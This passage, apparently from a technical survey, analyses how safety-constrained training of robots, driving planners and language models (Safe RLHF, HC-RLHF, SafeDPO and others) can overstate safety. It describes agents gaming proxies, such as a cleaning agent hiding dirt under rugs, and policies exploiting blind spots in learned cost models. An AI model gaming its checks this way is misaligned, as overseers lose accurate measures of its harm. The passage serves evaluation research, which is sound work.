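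The cost model also supplied the training signal, so GPT-4o's ratings are better evidence of a real improvement. About four fifths of the prompts that GPT-4o graded came from other collections, so the difference between the last two columns is not simply due to the cost model's error. On 100 prompts from the dataset that the cost model also graded, GPT-4o rated 94 percent of the RePO-trained Alpaca's responses safe, against 81 percent for Safe RLHF. On prompts about everyday physical dangers, the figures were 49 and 22 percent, so GPT-4o still rated about half of the RePO-trained model's responses unsafe.

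On the reward model used in training, the RePO version of Alpaca scored slightly higher for helpfulness than the original and the Safe RLHF version scored slightly lower, even though RePO's stricter constraint might be expected to make the model less helpful.

The comparison with Safe RLHF doesn't quite isolate the change to the constraint, although Peng and colleagues treat it as if it does. For Alpaca, they used a Safe RLHF model that others had already released, and for Llama, they trained RePO with a learning rate two and a half times that of Safe RLHF. The training curves, from runs repeated with five random seeds, are better evidence that the average was the problem.

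*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. At every cost level, the share of the new model's responses that exceed it must be no larger than the reference model's share. This rule is strict enough that neither of the two robots could replace the other, because the erratic robot has more episodes above 20 and the steady one has more above zero. But the rule limits harm only relative to the reference model, so if that model gives dangerous answers to 5 percent of prompts, the new model may do so too.

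### Failures that nobody listed

All these methods change how costs add up, but they don't assign a cost to anything that had none. Hitting the vase in PointGoal1 still has no cost, whether the limit is on the average, the worst tenth or the longest streak.

Osei's CleaningGridWorld shows how much an agent's behavior can depend on which actions the constraint lists. Osei trained two agents on a grid of 25 cells with four pieces of dirt and a bin. The sensor score counts the cells that look clean, up to a maximum of 24. The first agent, trained on the sensor score alone, reached 23 by putting rugs over dirt and delivered nothing to the bin. The second was trained on the same score minus 2 for each piece of dirt that it hid or was still holding at the end. It also reached a sensor score of 23, but it used no rugs and delivered two of the four pieces.

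The penalty alone does not explain those two deliveries. The second agent also trained for longer, and half of every training batch came from recorded demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version of the experiment, newer data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's real performance fell back toward the level of the agent with no penalty. The penalty discouraged hiding dirt, but the agent seems to have needed the demonstrations to learn honest cleaning.

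Osei's proof that the cost exactly measures the hidden failure rests on a short list. A piece of dirt can disappear from the sensor's view in only three ways:

| What happens to the dirt | Sensor score | Dirt disposed of | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent delivers it to the bin | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| The agent covers it with a rug | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| The agent is still holding it when time runs out | +1 | 0 | +1 |

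In every row the sensor's gain equals the dirt disposed of plus the cost, so the same must be true of the totals. For the second agent, Osei reports a gain of 3, two deliveries and a cost of 1. Since this agent used no rugs, it must have been holding a piece of dirt at the end, although Osei describes its final policy as free of such behavior.

The equation fails if the environment becomes slightly more complex. If the robot could sweep dirt under a cupboard, the sensor score would rise by one while disposal and cost stayed at zero, so a filthy room could have a perfect cost. The equation also depends on the robot carrying only one piece at a time. A robot that ended the episode holding three pieces would gain three points from the sensor but incur a cost of only 1, because the cost depends on whether the robot is holding dirt, not on how many pieces it holds. Osei warns against assuming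 that the result applies to other settings. Even within this environment, the agents were trained and tested on a single fixed layout.

### Driving scores with something missing

Benchmarks for self-driving cars combine many more measurements, but the list is still finite. NAVSIM, a widely used one, scores a planner's intended path over four seconds while other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. It multiplies two safety checks by a weighted average:

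score = (no at-fault collision × stays on road) × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each part runs from 0 to 1. The benchmark also measures whether the car drives in the correct direction, but the original version gives this measure a weight of zero.

In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested a score that does not count the direction of traffic. They built 42 pairs of paths that matched closely on everything the score counts, but with one path in each pair running against traffic. Those paths went the wrong way for 8.8 meters on average, but the mean difference in score was about 0.00002.

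Some developers now train planners on the NAVSIM score. ReCogDrive, which comes in two sizes, and NoRD first learn to imitate human drivers and are then trained by reinforcement learning with the score as the reward. The score is a reward to maximize rather than a cost to keep under a limit, but it includes the safety checks, so the same question arises about what a better score means. Zhu and colleagues evaluated each planner before and after reinforcement learning, on the original score and on separate tests. NAVSIM's second version requires driving in the correct direction and adds measures of lane keeping and comfort. The last two columns come from 288 difficult scenes in which the planner replans every half second, scored with the original formula.

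| Planner | Original NAVSIM score | Second version, hard scenes | Replanning, with simulated controller | Replanning, exact playback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.278 → 0.270 | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.263 → 0.255 | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.178 → 0.257 | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |

All three planners improved on the score they trained on. Both ReCogDrive planners also became slightly worse at keeping to the correct direction, which the reward did not measure. Their gains disappeared on the second version of the benchmark, where the small declines are within the margin of error. NoRD improved on every test, including direction, but it started from a much lower score and so had more ordinary mistakes to correct. Direction-keeping can therefore get worse when the reward leaves it out,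 but it does not always do so.

The last two columns differ only in how the simulator moves the car. With a simulated controller, the car follows the planned path about as well as steering and momentum allow, which smooths out abrupt movements. In exact playback, the simulator places the car exactly where the plan puts it. The ReCogDrive planners gained about 0.2 with the controller and lost about 0.2 in exact playback. They were trained on a score that the benchmark computes after smoothing, so they may have learned to plan erratic movements that the controller hid. Zhu and colleagues mention this possibility but have not isolated the cause. The playback result does not predict crashes on the road, because a real car has a controller, but it does show that the improvement depended on both the planner and the controller.

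A test can also leave out situations. nuPlan, another driving benchmark, replays recorded traffic in which dangerous moments are rare. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) introduces interPlan, a set of 80 harder scenarios made by modifying nuPlan's recordings to include accident sites, construction zones, jaywalkers and forced lane changes. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that had won the nuPlan competition, scored 92 out of 100 on ordinary nuPlan scenarios and 42 on interPlan.

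Much of that drop came from the planner getting stuck rather than becoming dangerous. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, so in the 30 lane-change scenarios it never reached its goal lane, though it had no collisions. At the accident sites it scored zero. interPlan also scores a car zero if it never passes an obstacle, which the nuPlan score does not do in the same way.

The jaywalking scenarios did reveal a safety problem. PDM-Closed scored 48 there, while a simpler planner scored 66, because PDM-Closed looks only two seconds ahead. In two scenarios, a collision was unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within that window. In another, PDM-Closed swerved around pedestrians at high speed instead of stopping.

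Later results on interPlan are better. *AGENTS-LLM* (2025) reports 51.9 for PDM-Closed in a setup that let it move further from the center of its lane, and *RAD-LAD* (2026) reports 74 for a planner that combines rules with a language model.

### Faults in the cost code

Even a well-chosen list of harms has to be turned into software. VLA-Arena is a benchmark and public leaderboard for vision-language-action models, which control robots using camera images and written instructions. It adds up penalties for events such as touching an obstacle or knocking something over, and readers take a lower total to mean a safer model. In November 2026, the audit *Rewarding Success as Risk* compared the evaluator in the benchmark's released version with a rewrite from that July.

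In the simplest test, the robot never moved, but the released evaluator recorded falls for 87 percent of teapots and all 1,950 objects in another group of tasks. The rewritten evaluator recorded no falls in 5,720 checks.

The released code detects a fall by comparing an object's position with a stored reference, and the stored references were wrong. In one group of tasks, the reference was about 7 centimeters above the surface where the object rested, and the code counts a drop of more than 5 centimeters as a fall. In the group with the teapots, the simulator stored each object's random orientation, then replaced the scene with a fixed starting arrangement without updating the reference. The code also misordered the four numbers that describe a rotation, which made it more sensitive to turning. This ordering mistake accounts for about a sixth of the false falls among the teapots.

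The released evaluator did not penalize the motionless robot, because it counts falls only when a robot completes its task. It gave penalties for falls that never happened to models that succeeded, but not to models that ran out of time. The audit used both evaluators to score the same recordings of two models, π₀ and SmolVLA, on the easiest level of a task with moving obstacles.

| | π₀ | SmolVLA |
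|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 500 | 600 |
| Share of tasks completed | 89% | 36% |
| Average cost, released evaluator | 6.36 | 3.92 |
| Average cost, rewritten evaluator | 1.08 | 15.30 |

The released evaluator rates SmolVLA as safer, while the rewritten one rates π₀ as much safer, even though both score the same movements. Without the penalty for falls, the released evaluator shows no clear difference between the two models. It rated π₀ as less safe mainly because π₀ completed more tasks.

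The released evaluator also missed contacts that had physical effects. In SmolVLA's failed episodes, it recorded an average cost of 0.3 for touching obstacles, while the rewritten evaluator recorded 19. The audit found that in 79 percent of the episodes where only the rewritten evaluator recorded contact, an obstacle had moved more than 2 centimeters or tilted by at least 30 degrees. The rewritten evaluator has its own bias, because failed episodes last longer and leave more time for contact to add up. These episodes account for nearly all of the gap between the two models, whose costs were almost the same when they succeeded.

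This is a measurement fault, not a case of training against a cost. The audit ran the models as their developers had released them, and their scores did not come from learning to exploit the bug. The bug made capable models look more dangerous by recording costs they had not incurred. Circular evaluation tends to have the opposite effect, making models look safer than they are. In training, however, a model under a strict limit on this cost could satisfy the limit by failing tasks, since unfinished tasks incur almost no cost.

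The audit also looked for traces of the faulty code in published results. In one group of tasks, a quirk of the released evaluator makes the average cost exactly ten times the success rate, and 26 of the 30 leaderboard entries fit that pattern. Those entries could have come from the faulty evaluator, but the match doesn't prove that they did. At the time of the audit, anyone who installed the benchmark through Python's standard package index still received the faulty version. The July rewrite that removed the false falls was labeled a "non-breaking" bug fix, with no warning that old and new scores were not comparable.

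## Learned cost models that train and grade the same language model

An auditor could find the faults in VLA-Arena's evaluator by reading its code. Nobody can write code that recognizes every harmful answer a language model might give, so developers usually train a second model, the cost model, on answers that people have labeled. Its scores serve the same purpose as the hospital robot's bumper, but nobody can find the cost model's blind spots by reading rules.

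### From human labels to a number

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought constrained training from robotics to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns from people's comparisons of its answers. The paper's harm labels follow a scheme from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a sister project at Peking University.

Labelers first check a question and its answer together against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime, and mark the pair safe only if none applies. A polite refusal to a harmful question therefore counts as safe. They then rank several answers to the same question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and must place every safe answer above every unsafe one. The larger BeaverTails dataset has about 334,000 safety labels on nearly 100,000 distinct pairs. Labelers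 agreed with each other on 82 percent of the safety labels but only 61 percent of the harmlessness comparisons.

The cost model is a 7-billion-parameter language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, C, for each answer. For every ranked pair of answers, training reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(C_worse − C_better) − log σ(s_worse × C_worse) − log σ(s_better × C_better)

"Worse" means more harmful. The sign s is +1 for an answer that labelers marked unsafe and −1 for one they marked safe, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks as the more harmful answer's cost rises above the other's. The other two shrink as the costs of unsafe answers rise above zero and the costs of safe answers fall below it.

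If an unsafe answer has a cost of 2 and a safe one has a cost of −1, the three terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, for a loss of 0.49. If both costs rise by 4, the first term, which ranks the answers, stays the same because the gap is still 3. But the safe answer now has a cost of 3, and a positive cost marks it as unsafe, so the loss rises to 3.10. The two label terms make zero the border between safe and unsafe, since the ranking term only puts answers in order.

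### Training against the learned cost

Dai and colleagues start from a strict requirement that every answer to every prompt should have a cost of zero or less. They then replace it with a limit on the average, which is easier to enforce but lets very safe answers offset unsafe ones. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. Training raises a learned helpfulness score minus λ times the cost, with an extra penalty for drifting far from the starting model, and adjusts the multiplier as it goes:

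λ ← λ × exp(α λ (Ĉ − d))

Here Ĉ is a moving average of the cost model's scores, d is the limit and α is a step size. With α = 0.04, λ = 1, Ĉ = 2 and d = −3, one update raises λ by about 22 percent.

Dai and colleagues began with Alpaca-7B and went through the cycle three times, producing Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round, crowdworkers labeled the current model's answers, and the researchers trained new helpfulness and cost models on those labels. From the second round on, they also attacked the latest model by hand and added prompts that had drawn harmful answers. This partly protects against blind spots in the cost models. If Beaver-v1 had learned to write harmful answers that the first cost model scored as safe, the labelers would have seen some of them before the researchers trained the second cost model. It doesn't help with harm that the labelers overlook.

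### How independent the checks on Safe RLHF were

BeaverTails includes an early test of the method, a plot of the costs of Alpaca's answers before and after training. The whole distribution shifts toward lower cost. Ji and colleagues take this as a sign of greater harmlessness, but the costs came from the same cost model that supplied the training signal, so the plot measures compliance with that model. They also had GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, compare the two models' answers, and it rated the trained model's answers better on harmlessness 83 percent of the time.

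Dai and colleagues took more care. They trained a "unified" cost model on a balanced sample of labels from all three rounds and used it to grade every version of Beaver, but never to train a policy. It could therefore reveal errors specific to one cost model's training run. But it had the same design and loss function as the cost models used in training, and it learned from the same rounds of labels, so it probably shared most of the errors that came from those sources.

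On test data, the unified model ranked 70.44 percent of pairs correctly and classified 85.83 percent of answers correctly as safe or unsafe. Given how often the labelers disagreed, this may be close to the best such labels allow. The unified model is still too inaccurate to measure a low rate of harm. Suppose it makes mistakes equally often on safe and unsafe answers, and a language model answers harmfully 2.45 percent of the time. The unified model would flag about 16 percent of the answers, and 87 percent of those flags would be false alarms.

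Crowdworkers labeled answers to a separate set of evaluation prompts and found 53.08 percent of Alpaca's answers harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of Beaver-v3's. The set combined prompts written for the 14 categories, open-source prompts kept out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks. These labels are by far the best evidence in the paper. If Beaver-v3 had merely learned to exploit the cost model, the crowdworkers would probably have noticed and labeled more of its answers harmful.

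The human evaluators were not fully independent of the training, however. The paper describes one workforce of 70 annotators, hired through a contractor, who had to match the researchers' answers at least 90 percent of the time to qualify. The researchers also checked a sample of each batch and required 90 percent agreement. The evaluation labels were new, but they apparently came from the same annotators, working with the same 14 categories. If these annotators tended to pass any answer that opened with a warning, even when harmful instructions followed, the cost model would learn to score such answers as safe, the policy would learn to write them, and the annotators would pass them again in the evaluation. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the human check could not have revealed it.

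Dai and colleagues used GPT-4 as a check from outside this group. They had both GPT-4 and people compare the models' answers in pairs, then converted the results to Elo ratings. On harmlessness, Beaver-v3 gained 238 points over Alpaca according to people and 268 according to GPT-4. Under the usual Elo formula, those gains correspond to winning about 80 and 82 percent of comparisons with Alpaca. The close match makes it less likely that a quirk of the labelers explains the improvement. Helpfulness ratings also rose, so Beaver-v3 had not simply learned to refuse everything.

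A comparison can't confirm the 2.45 percent, though, because the winning answer may also be harmful. In tests by Peng and colleagues, GPT-4o rated a much larger share of a released Safe RLHF model's answers unsafe, but the prompts differed and GPT-4o may have been a stricter judge. Safe RLHF made the model much safer on the kinds of prompts its developers had in mind, but the low rate of harm may not hold for other prompts or judges.

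### A statistical guarantee about the cost model's score

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address the part of the overstatement that comes from sampling, C − Ĉ. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside before training. It trains a candidate model under a constraint stricter than the real one, then scores the candidate's answers to the reserved prompts and computes an upper bound on its average cost:

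U = Ĉ + t × s / √m

Here m is the number of answers, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t comes from Student's t distribution. The method returns the candidate only if U is at or below zero. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the original model.

With 4,000 answers and a permitted failure probability, δ, of 10 percent, t is about 1.28. If the costs have a standard deviation of 5, the margin is about 0.10, so a candidate with an average cost of −0.2 would pass and one with −0.05 would not.

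According to the theorem, the method has at most a δ probability of returning a model whose expected cost is above the limit. The proof assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for thousands of answers, and that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test set. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption may fail when people rephrase requests to get around the model's defenses.

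The guarantee covers C, the cost model's expected score, but not H, the harm. Suppose a candidate gives dangerous answers to a tenth of all prompts, and the cost model scores each dangerous answer −5 and every other answer −3. The average is −3.2, so the candidate passes easily. Every step of the proof holds, and testing more prompts would only make the developers more certain that the average is −3.2.

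HC-RLHF also weakens the link between the cost model and the safety labels. Chittepu and colleagues drop the loss's two label terms and keep only its ranking term, because they regard the label terms as artificially inflating and deflating costs. Without those terms, adding a constant to every cost leaves the loss unchanged, and the constant can differ between prompts because each comparison involves two answers to the same prompt. The ranking loss therefore gives no reason to expect that zero separates safe answers from unsafe ones, or that averaging costs across prompts is meaningful. If both answers to a training prompt were dangerous, the less dangerous one could still get a cost well below zero. A penalty on large scores, which the original Safe RLHF recipe used in some rounds, would pull the costs toward zero, but zero would then mark the middle of the scores rather than the boundary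 between safe and unsafe answers.

The HC-RLHF paper tests the guarantee by running the method 30 times on a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, with resampled training sets of 1,000 examples and a permitted failure rate of 10 percent. A run counted as a failure if the returned model's average cost on a large held-out dataset was above zero, and none of the runs failed. If the true failure rate were 10 percent, 30 runs without a failure would happen only about 4 percent of the time, so the result supports the theorem. But every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show the test stopping a bad model. And since the cost model used in training also defined failure, the count would be zero even if all 30 models had learned to exploit the same flaw in it.

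Another experiment compared Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF by training Llama 3.2-3B with increasingly strict limits on the learned cost. Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. Each method was run once at each limit, and the cost model again graded the outputs. The results are good evidence that HC-RLHF controls the learned cost more reliably.

The only outside check compares HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF. The paper calls the judge GPT-4, but the appendix identifies it as gpt-4o-mini, a smaller model. On 100 unseen prompts, the judge rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF's less harmful 29 times, with 25 ties. If the two methods were equally good, a lead at least this large for either one would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. A similar comparison using Qwen2.5-3B came out 49 to 33. These results suggest a real but modest improvement.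 They don't give the share of harmful answers for either model, so the paper has no independent measure corresponding to its guarantee.

### Alarming words in harmless answers

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly et al., October 2025) argues that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words rather than their meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the language model replies that it can't be done without proper tools and suggests calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scores this reply as unsafe. It also penalizes an answer that calls social engineering dangerous and unethical and refuses to explain it.

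These errors exaggerate harm, but they could still mislead developers once training begins. A policy can lower its predicted cost by avoiding words such as "illegal" or "dangerous", though its answers may be no safer. It might even stop giving useful warnings.

The examples are convincing as individual mistakes, but the broader measurements are puzzling. On 1,000 test examples, Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model correctly labeled all 534 unsafe answers but also labeled 422 of the 466 safe ones unsafe. Its accuracy was 58 percent, whereas Dai and colleagues reported 85 to 96 percent for their cost models. In another test, the same cost model labeled only 11 of 100 answers from a Safe RLHF model safe, which is odd for a policy trained to satisfy it. In tests by Peng and colleagues, by contrast, a Safe RLHF model scored well on its cost model.

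A cost model that reacts to keywords could produce these results, but so could a shifted zero line or text fed to the model in the wrong format. A direct test would score pairs of answers that mean the same thing, one with alarming words and one without.

Pandit and colleagues' mathematical argument doesn't settle the matter either. They consider a safe answer that labelers always rank as slightly more harmful than another safe answer with a cost of −0.9. The rankings push the first answer's cost up, and its safe label pushes it down. With about two rankings for every label, the cost ends up above zero, which counts as unsafe. But in the loss that Dai and colleagues published, each ranking comes with a label for both answers. The two effects then balance at −0.45, so the answer still counts as safe. A second worked example by Pandit and colleagues puts the safe answer where the formula expects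 the more harmful one. With the two in the right order, the loss is about 0.4, not the 12.2 they report.

The replacement cost model starts from Llama-2-7B-chat, which already had safety training, and learns only to classify answers as safe or unsafe. It was trained on 2,500 examples, many of them about jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The method also replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies whenever average cost exceeds the limit. The "certifiable" part is a theorem that a large enough penalty keeps any violation of the limit small. Like the HC-RLHF guarantee, this theorem applies to the learned cost.

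One of the paper's main comparisons is circular because the new cost model grades a policy it helped train. On 120 jailbreak prompts, it rated 98 of the Safe RLHF policy's answers unsafe, but only 14 of the new policy's. The comparison could easily favor the new policy, which was trained to satisfy this cost model, because the Safe RLHF policy was trained to satisfy a different one.

A revised version of the paper largely avoids this circularity. Policies trained with each combination of cost model and penalty were tested on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Human reviewers graded the answers, and so did WildGuard, another research group's safety classifier, which was not used in the training.

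| Cost model used in training | Penalty | Safe according to people | Safe according to WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive | 57.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed | 67.5% | 63.5% |
| New | Adaptive | 71.0% | 68.0% |
| New | Fixed | 91.5% | 93.5% |

Human reviewers and WildGuard rank the four policies in the same order, so the new method's advantage is not just an artifact of its own cost model. The evaluation still overlaps with the training data, however. According to the paper, the labeling was done in-house, so the reviewers may have applied the same idea of harm that went into the training labels. About 200 of the prompts collected for the cost model's dataset are also in the style of JailbreakBench, which may have made the benchmark easier for the new method.

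The two cost models differ in their starting model and data as well as their type of label, so the experiment doesn't show that keywords were the problem. Earlier evidence on labels favors rankings. When Ji and colleagues replaced their ranking-based cost model with a set of 14 harm classifiers, GPT-4's preference for the trained model's answers over Alpaca's on harmlessness fell from 83 percent to 65 percent at best. Dai and colleagues also got weaker results from a safety classifier. The gains in the new paper may come more from a better starting model and more relevant examples than from dropping the rankings.

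### Grading a model trained directly on the labels

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference, describes a way to train a language model for safety without a cost model. The method adapts direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers by making the preferred one more likely. Each pair comes with a human judgment of which answer is more helpful and a safety label for each answer. If the more helpful answer is safe, the pair stays as it is. If only the less helpful answer is safe, the method reverses the preference so that the model learns to prefer the safe one. If both are unsafe, the method discards the pair.

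Kim and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the ideal result of this training never gives an unsafe answer. That is stricter than a limit on the average, but "unsafe" still means whatever the safety labels mark as unsafe. Discarding pairs also removes from training any prompt that produced only unsafe answers, and those may be the prompts on which the model most needs improvement.

The SafeDPO experiments used about 27,000 training examples and 3,000 test examples from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset from the Safe RLHF project. Part of the main comparison counts an answer as harmless if its cost is at or below zero, the convention that Safe RLHF introduced. SafeDPO never trains against a cost model, so it has less opportunity than Safe RLHF to exploit one. But a cost model that follows this convention probably learned from the same family of labels as SafeDPO, in which case both would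 reproduce the labelers' mistakes. Another part of the comparison scores answers from 0 to 10 and counts those above five as harmless. The paper also uses XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, to check whether the model refuses too often. This test can't detect harm that the labels missed.

The next table shows how much each grader had in common with the signal used in training.

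| Study | Grader | Same model as the training signal? | Same training data? | Same labelers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, BeaverTails | Cost model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ji and colleagues, BeaverTails | GPT-4 | No | Undisclosed | No |
| Dai and colleagues | Unified cost model | No | Largely | Yes |
| Dai and colleagues | Crowdworkers | No | No, new labels | Apparently |
| Dai and colleagues | GPT-4 | No | Undisclosed | No |
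| Peng and colleagues | Cost model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Peng and colleagues | GPT-4o | No | Undisclosed | No |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Cost model on held-out prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chittepu and colleagues | gpt-4o-mini | No | Undisclosed | No |
| Pandit and colleagues | Their own cost model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pandit and colleagues | Human reviewers | No | No, new labels | Possibly |
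| Pandit and colleagues | WildGuard | No | No known overlap | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Cost at or below zero | No | Probably | Probably |

The studies also share data. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on the Peking University labels, Kim and colleagues trained their policy on them, and Pandit and colleagues included 550 examples from the Safe RLHF dataset in their own. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their labelers had similar cultural backgrounds and that the 14 categories may not cover every kind of harm. If these labels consistently miss some kind of harm, several of the methods could miss it too, and the agreement between their results would make them look better supported than they are.

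## Why optimization makes the trained-against score overstate safety

A cost signal can understate or overstate harm. The hospital robot's bumper misses people behind it, while Safe RLHF's cost model scored a harmless suggestion to call a locksmith as unsafe. If these errors were balanced, they would roughly cancel out in an average. But training favors policies with low cost scores, and a policy is more likely to score low if the signal understates its harm. This happens even if the signal's only fault is random noise. The gap between measured and actual harm is harder to close when the signal has systematic errors, and it can grow much larger when exploiting those errors also earns reward.

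### Choosing the lowest of several noisy measurements

Suppose engineers have trained 20 robots for a task with a cost limit of 25, and all 20 have a true average cost of 30. The engineers can test each robot on only a limited number of episodes, so each measurement is off by a random amount, with a standard error of 5. Any one robot has a 16 percent chance of passing by luck. But the engineers pick the robot with the lowest measurement, and the lowest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean:

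30 − 1.87 × 5 ≈ 20.7

There is about a 97 percent chance that at least one of the 20 robots will pass. The chosen robot appears to be well within the limit, although it is no safer than the other 19.

Each of the 20 measurements is unbiased, so the bias comes entirely from choosing among them. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where the option with the highest estimated value tends to fall short of its estimate. With three equally good options, the average shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. It rises to about 2 with 30 options, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

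The disappointment shrinks when the options differ more, because the best one then tends to be chosen. But it shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. When they are three standard deviations apart, it falls to 0.07. Robots trained by similar methods probably have similar costs, and the bias is largest when the options are similar.

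Engineers with a safety limit often pick the policy that earns the most reward among those that pass, rather than the one with the lowest cost. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that choosing the most heavily optimized policy that still looks safe also favors estimates that understate risk. In the example with 20 robots, those that pass have an average measured cost of 22.4, so the one that earns the most reward will look about 7.6 points safer than it is.

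Running the chosen robot on new episodes corrects this error. Its new measurements will average 30, and it will fail the test 84 percent of the time. Testing every robot on four times as many episodes would also help, by halving the standard error and raising the lowest measurement to about 25.3 on average. Smith and Winkler propose a statistical correction that pulls each estimate toward what the analyst expected beforehand, but the analyst needs a reasonable idea of how much the options differ. In simulations, *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that the uncorrected estimate did best when the true differences were large, while cross-fitting, which uses separate data for choosing and for estimating, did best when the options were similar.

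The same bias arises during training. Many safe reinforcement learning algorithms use a critic, a neural network that predicts the future cost of each action. When the policy exceeds its cost limit, training shifts it toward actions with low predicted costs, which are disproportionately those whose costs the critic underestimates. If three actions each have a true cost of 10 and the predictions have a standard error of 2, the lowest prediction averages 8.3. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared critics' predictions with average costs over 1,000 episodes and found the predictions consistently too low for both CPO and a Lagrangian method. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that underestimated costs cause methods that learn from older data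 to exceed the limit. The underestimation makes training less safe, but it doesn't distort a result that engineers get by counting costs in new episodes.

### Choosing policies whose harm the signal understates

Now suppose the engineers can run as many episodes as they like, so they know each policy's expected cost C exactly. The signal itself may still be wrong about a given policy. Write its error as Z, so that C = H + Z, where H is the harm. If harm and error vary independently across policies and both follow normal distributions, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the true value that a measured value implies. They state it for rewards, but it works equally well for costs. When the errors average zero, it reads:

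expected H, given C = c:  μ + (c − μ) × Var(H) / (Var(H) + Var(Z))

Here μ is the average harm across policies and Var is the variance. Suppose the average is 50, harm and error have equal variance, and the engineers find a policy with a measured harm of 20. The fraction is then one half, so the policy's expected harm is 50 − 30 × ½ = 35. On average, half of such a policy's 30-point advantage comes from lower harm and half from error in its favor.

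With a limit of 25, this policy passes by 5 points but on average exceeds the limit by 10. If the standard deviations of harm and error are both 15, the chance that its harm is actually within the limit is about 17 percent. The expected harm depends heavily on the quality of the signal:

| Variance of the error, relative to that of harm | Correlation between signal and harm | Expected harm at a measured cost of 20 |
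|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 0.95 | 23 |
| Equal | 0.71 | 35 |
| Four times | 0.45 | 44 |

The policy would score 20 again on new episodes, so testing it on them doesn't correct this error. A second measure with unrelated errors would give 35 on average, because the engineers did not choose the policy for its errors on that measure.

In this model, choosing a lower score still reduces harm, but with equal variances, each point of measured improvement brings only half a point of real improvement. The score therefore overstates safety more and more as the policies get safer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton note that if this were the only effect, the true reward could never fall as the measured reward rose. In their experiments it eventually did, which they attribute mainly to the learned reward model failing on outputs unlike its training data.

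### Rare errors among the best scores

The formula requires errors to follow a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. A blind spot can instead produce no error for most policies and a huge error for a few. Suppose harm averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the signal is exactly right for 999 of every 1,000 policies. The remaining policy is in a blind spot and scores 5 however much harm it does. The correlation between signal and harm is 0.99, which any auditor would consider excellent. The table shows what happens when engineers pick at random from the policies that score below a given cutoff.

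| Cutoff | Share of selected policies in the blind spot | Average signal | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 0.2% | 42 | 42 |
| Below 30 | 4% | 25 | 27 |
| Below 20 | 43% | 12 | 31 |
| Below 10 | 97% | 5 | 49 |

A moderate cutoff works well, but a strict one selects almost only policies in the signal's blind spots, because genuinely low harm is even rarer than the signal's failures. These blind-spot policies are about as harmful as an average policy.

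*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves a general version of this result. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The effect is weak when the measure's errors are normally distributed, but when extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively related among the top scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to errors that are not independent of the goal.

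### How reward favors a filter's mistakes

So far, the engineers have chosen by cost, and errors have entered by chance. Reward can make matters worse. Reward, rather than chance, led the hospital robot to drive in reverse, because that let it keep driving fast.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyzed how this works in a system that chooses among a language model's answers without further training. The model writes N answers to the same prompt. A safety filter, itself a learned model, rejects some of them, and the system returns the remaining answer that a separate reward model scores highest. Wachi and colleagues call it safety hacking when the returned answer has passed the filter but is unsafe.

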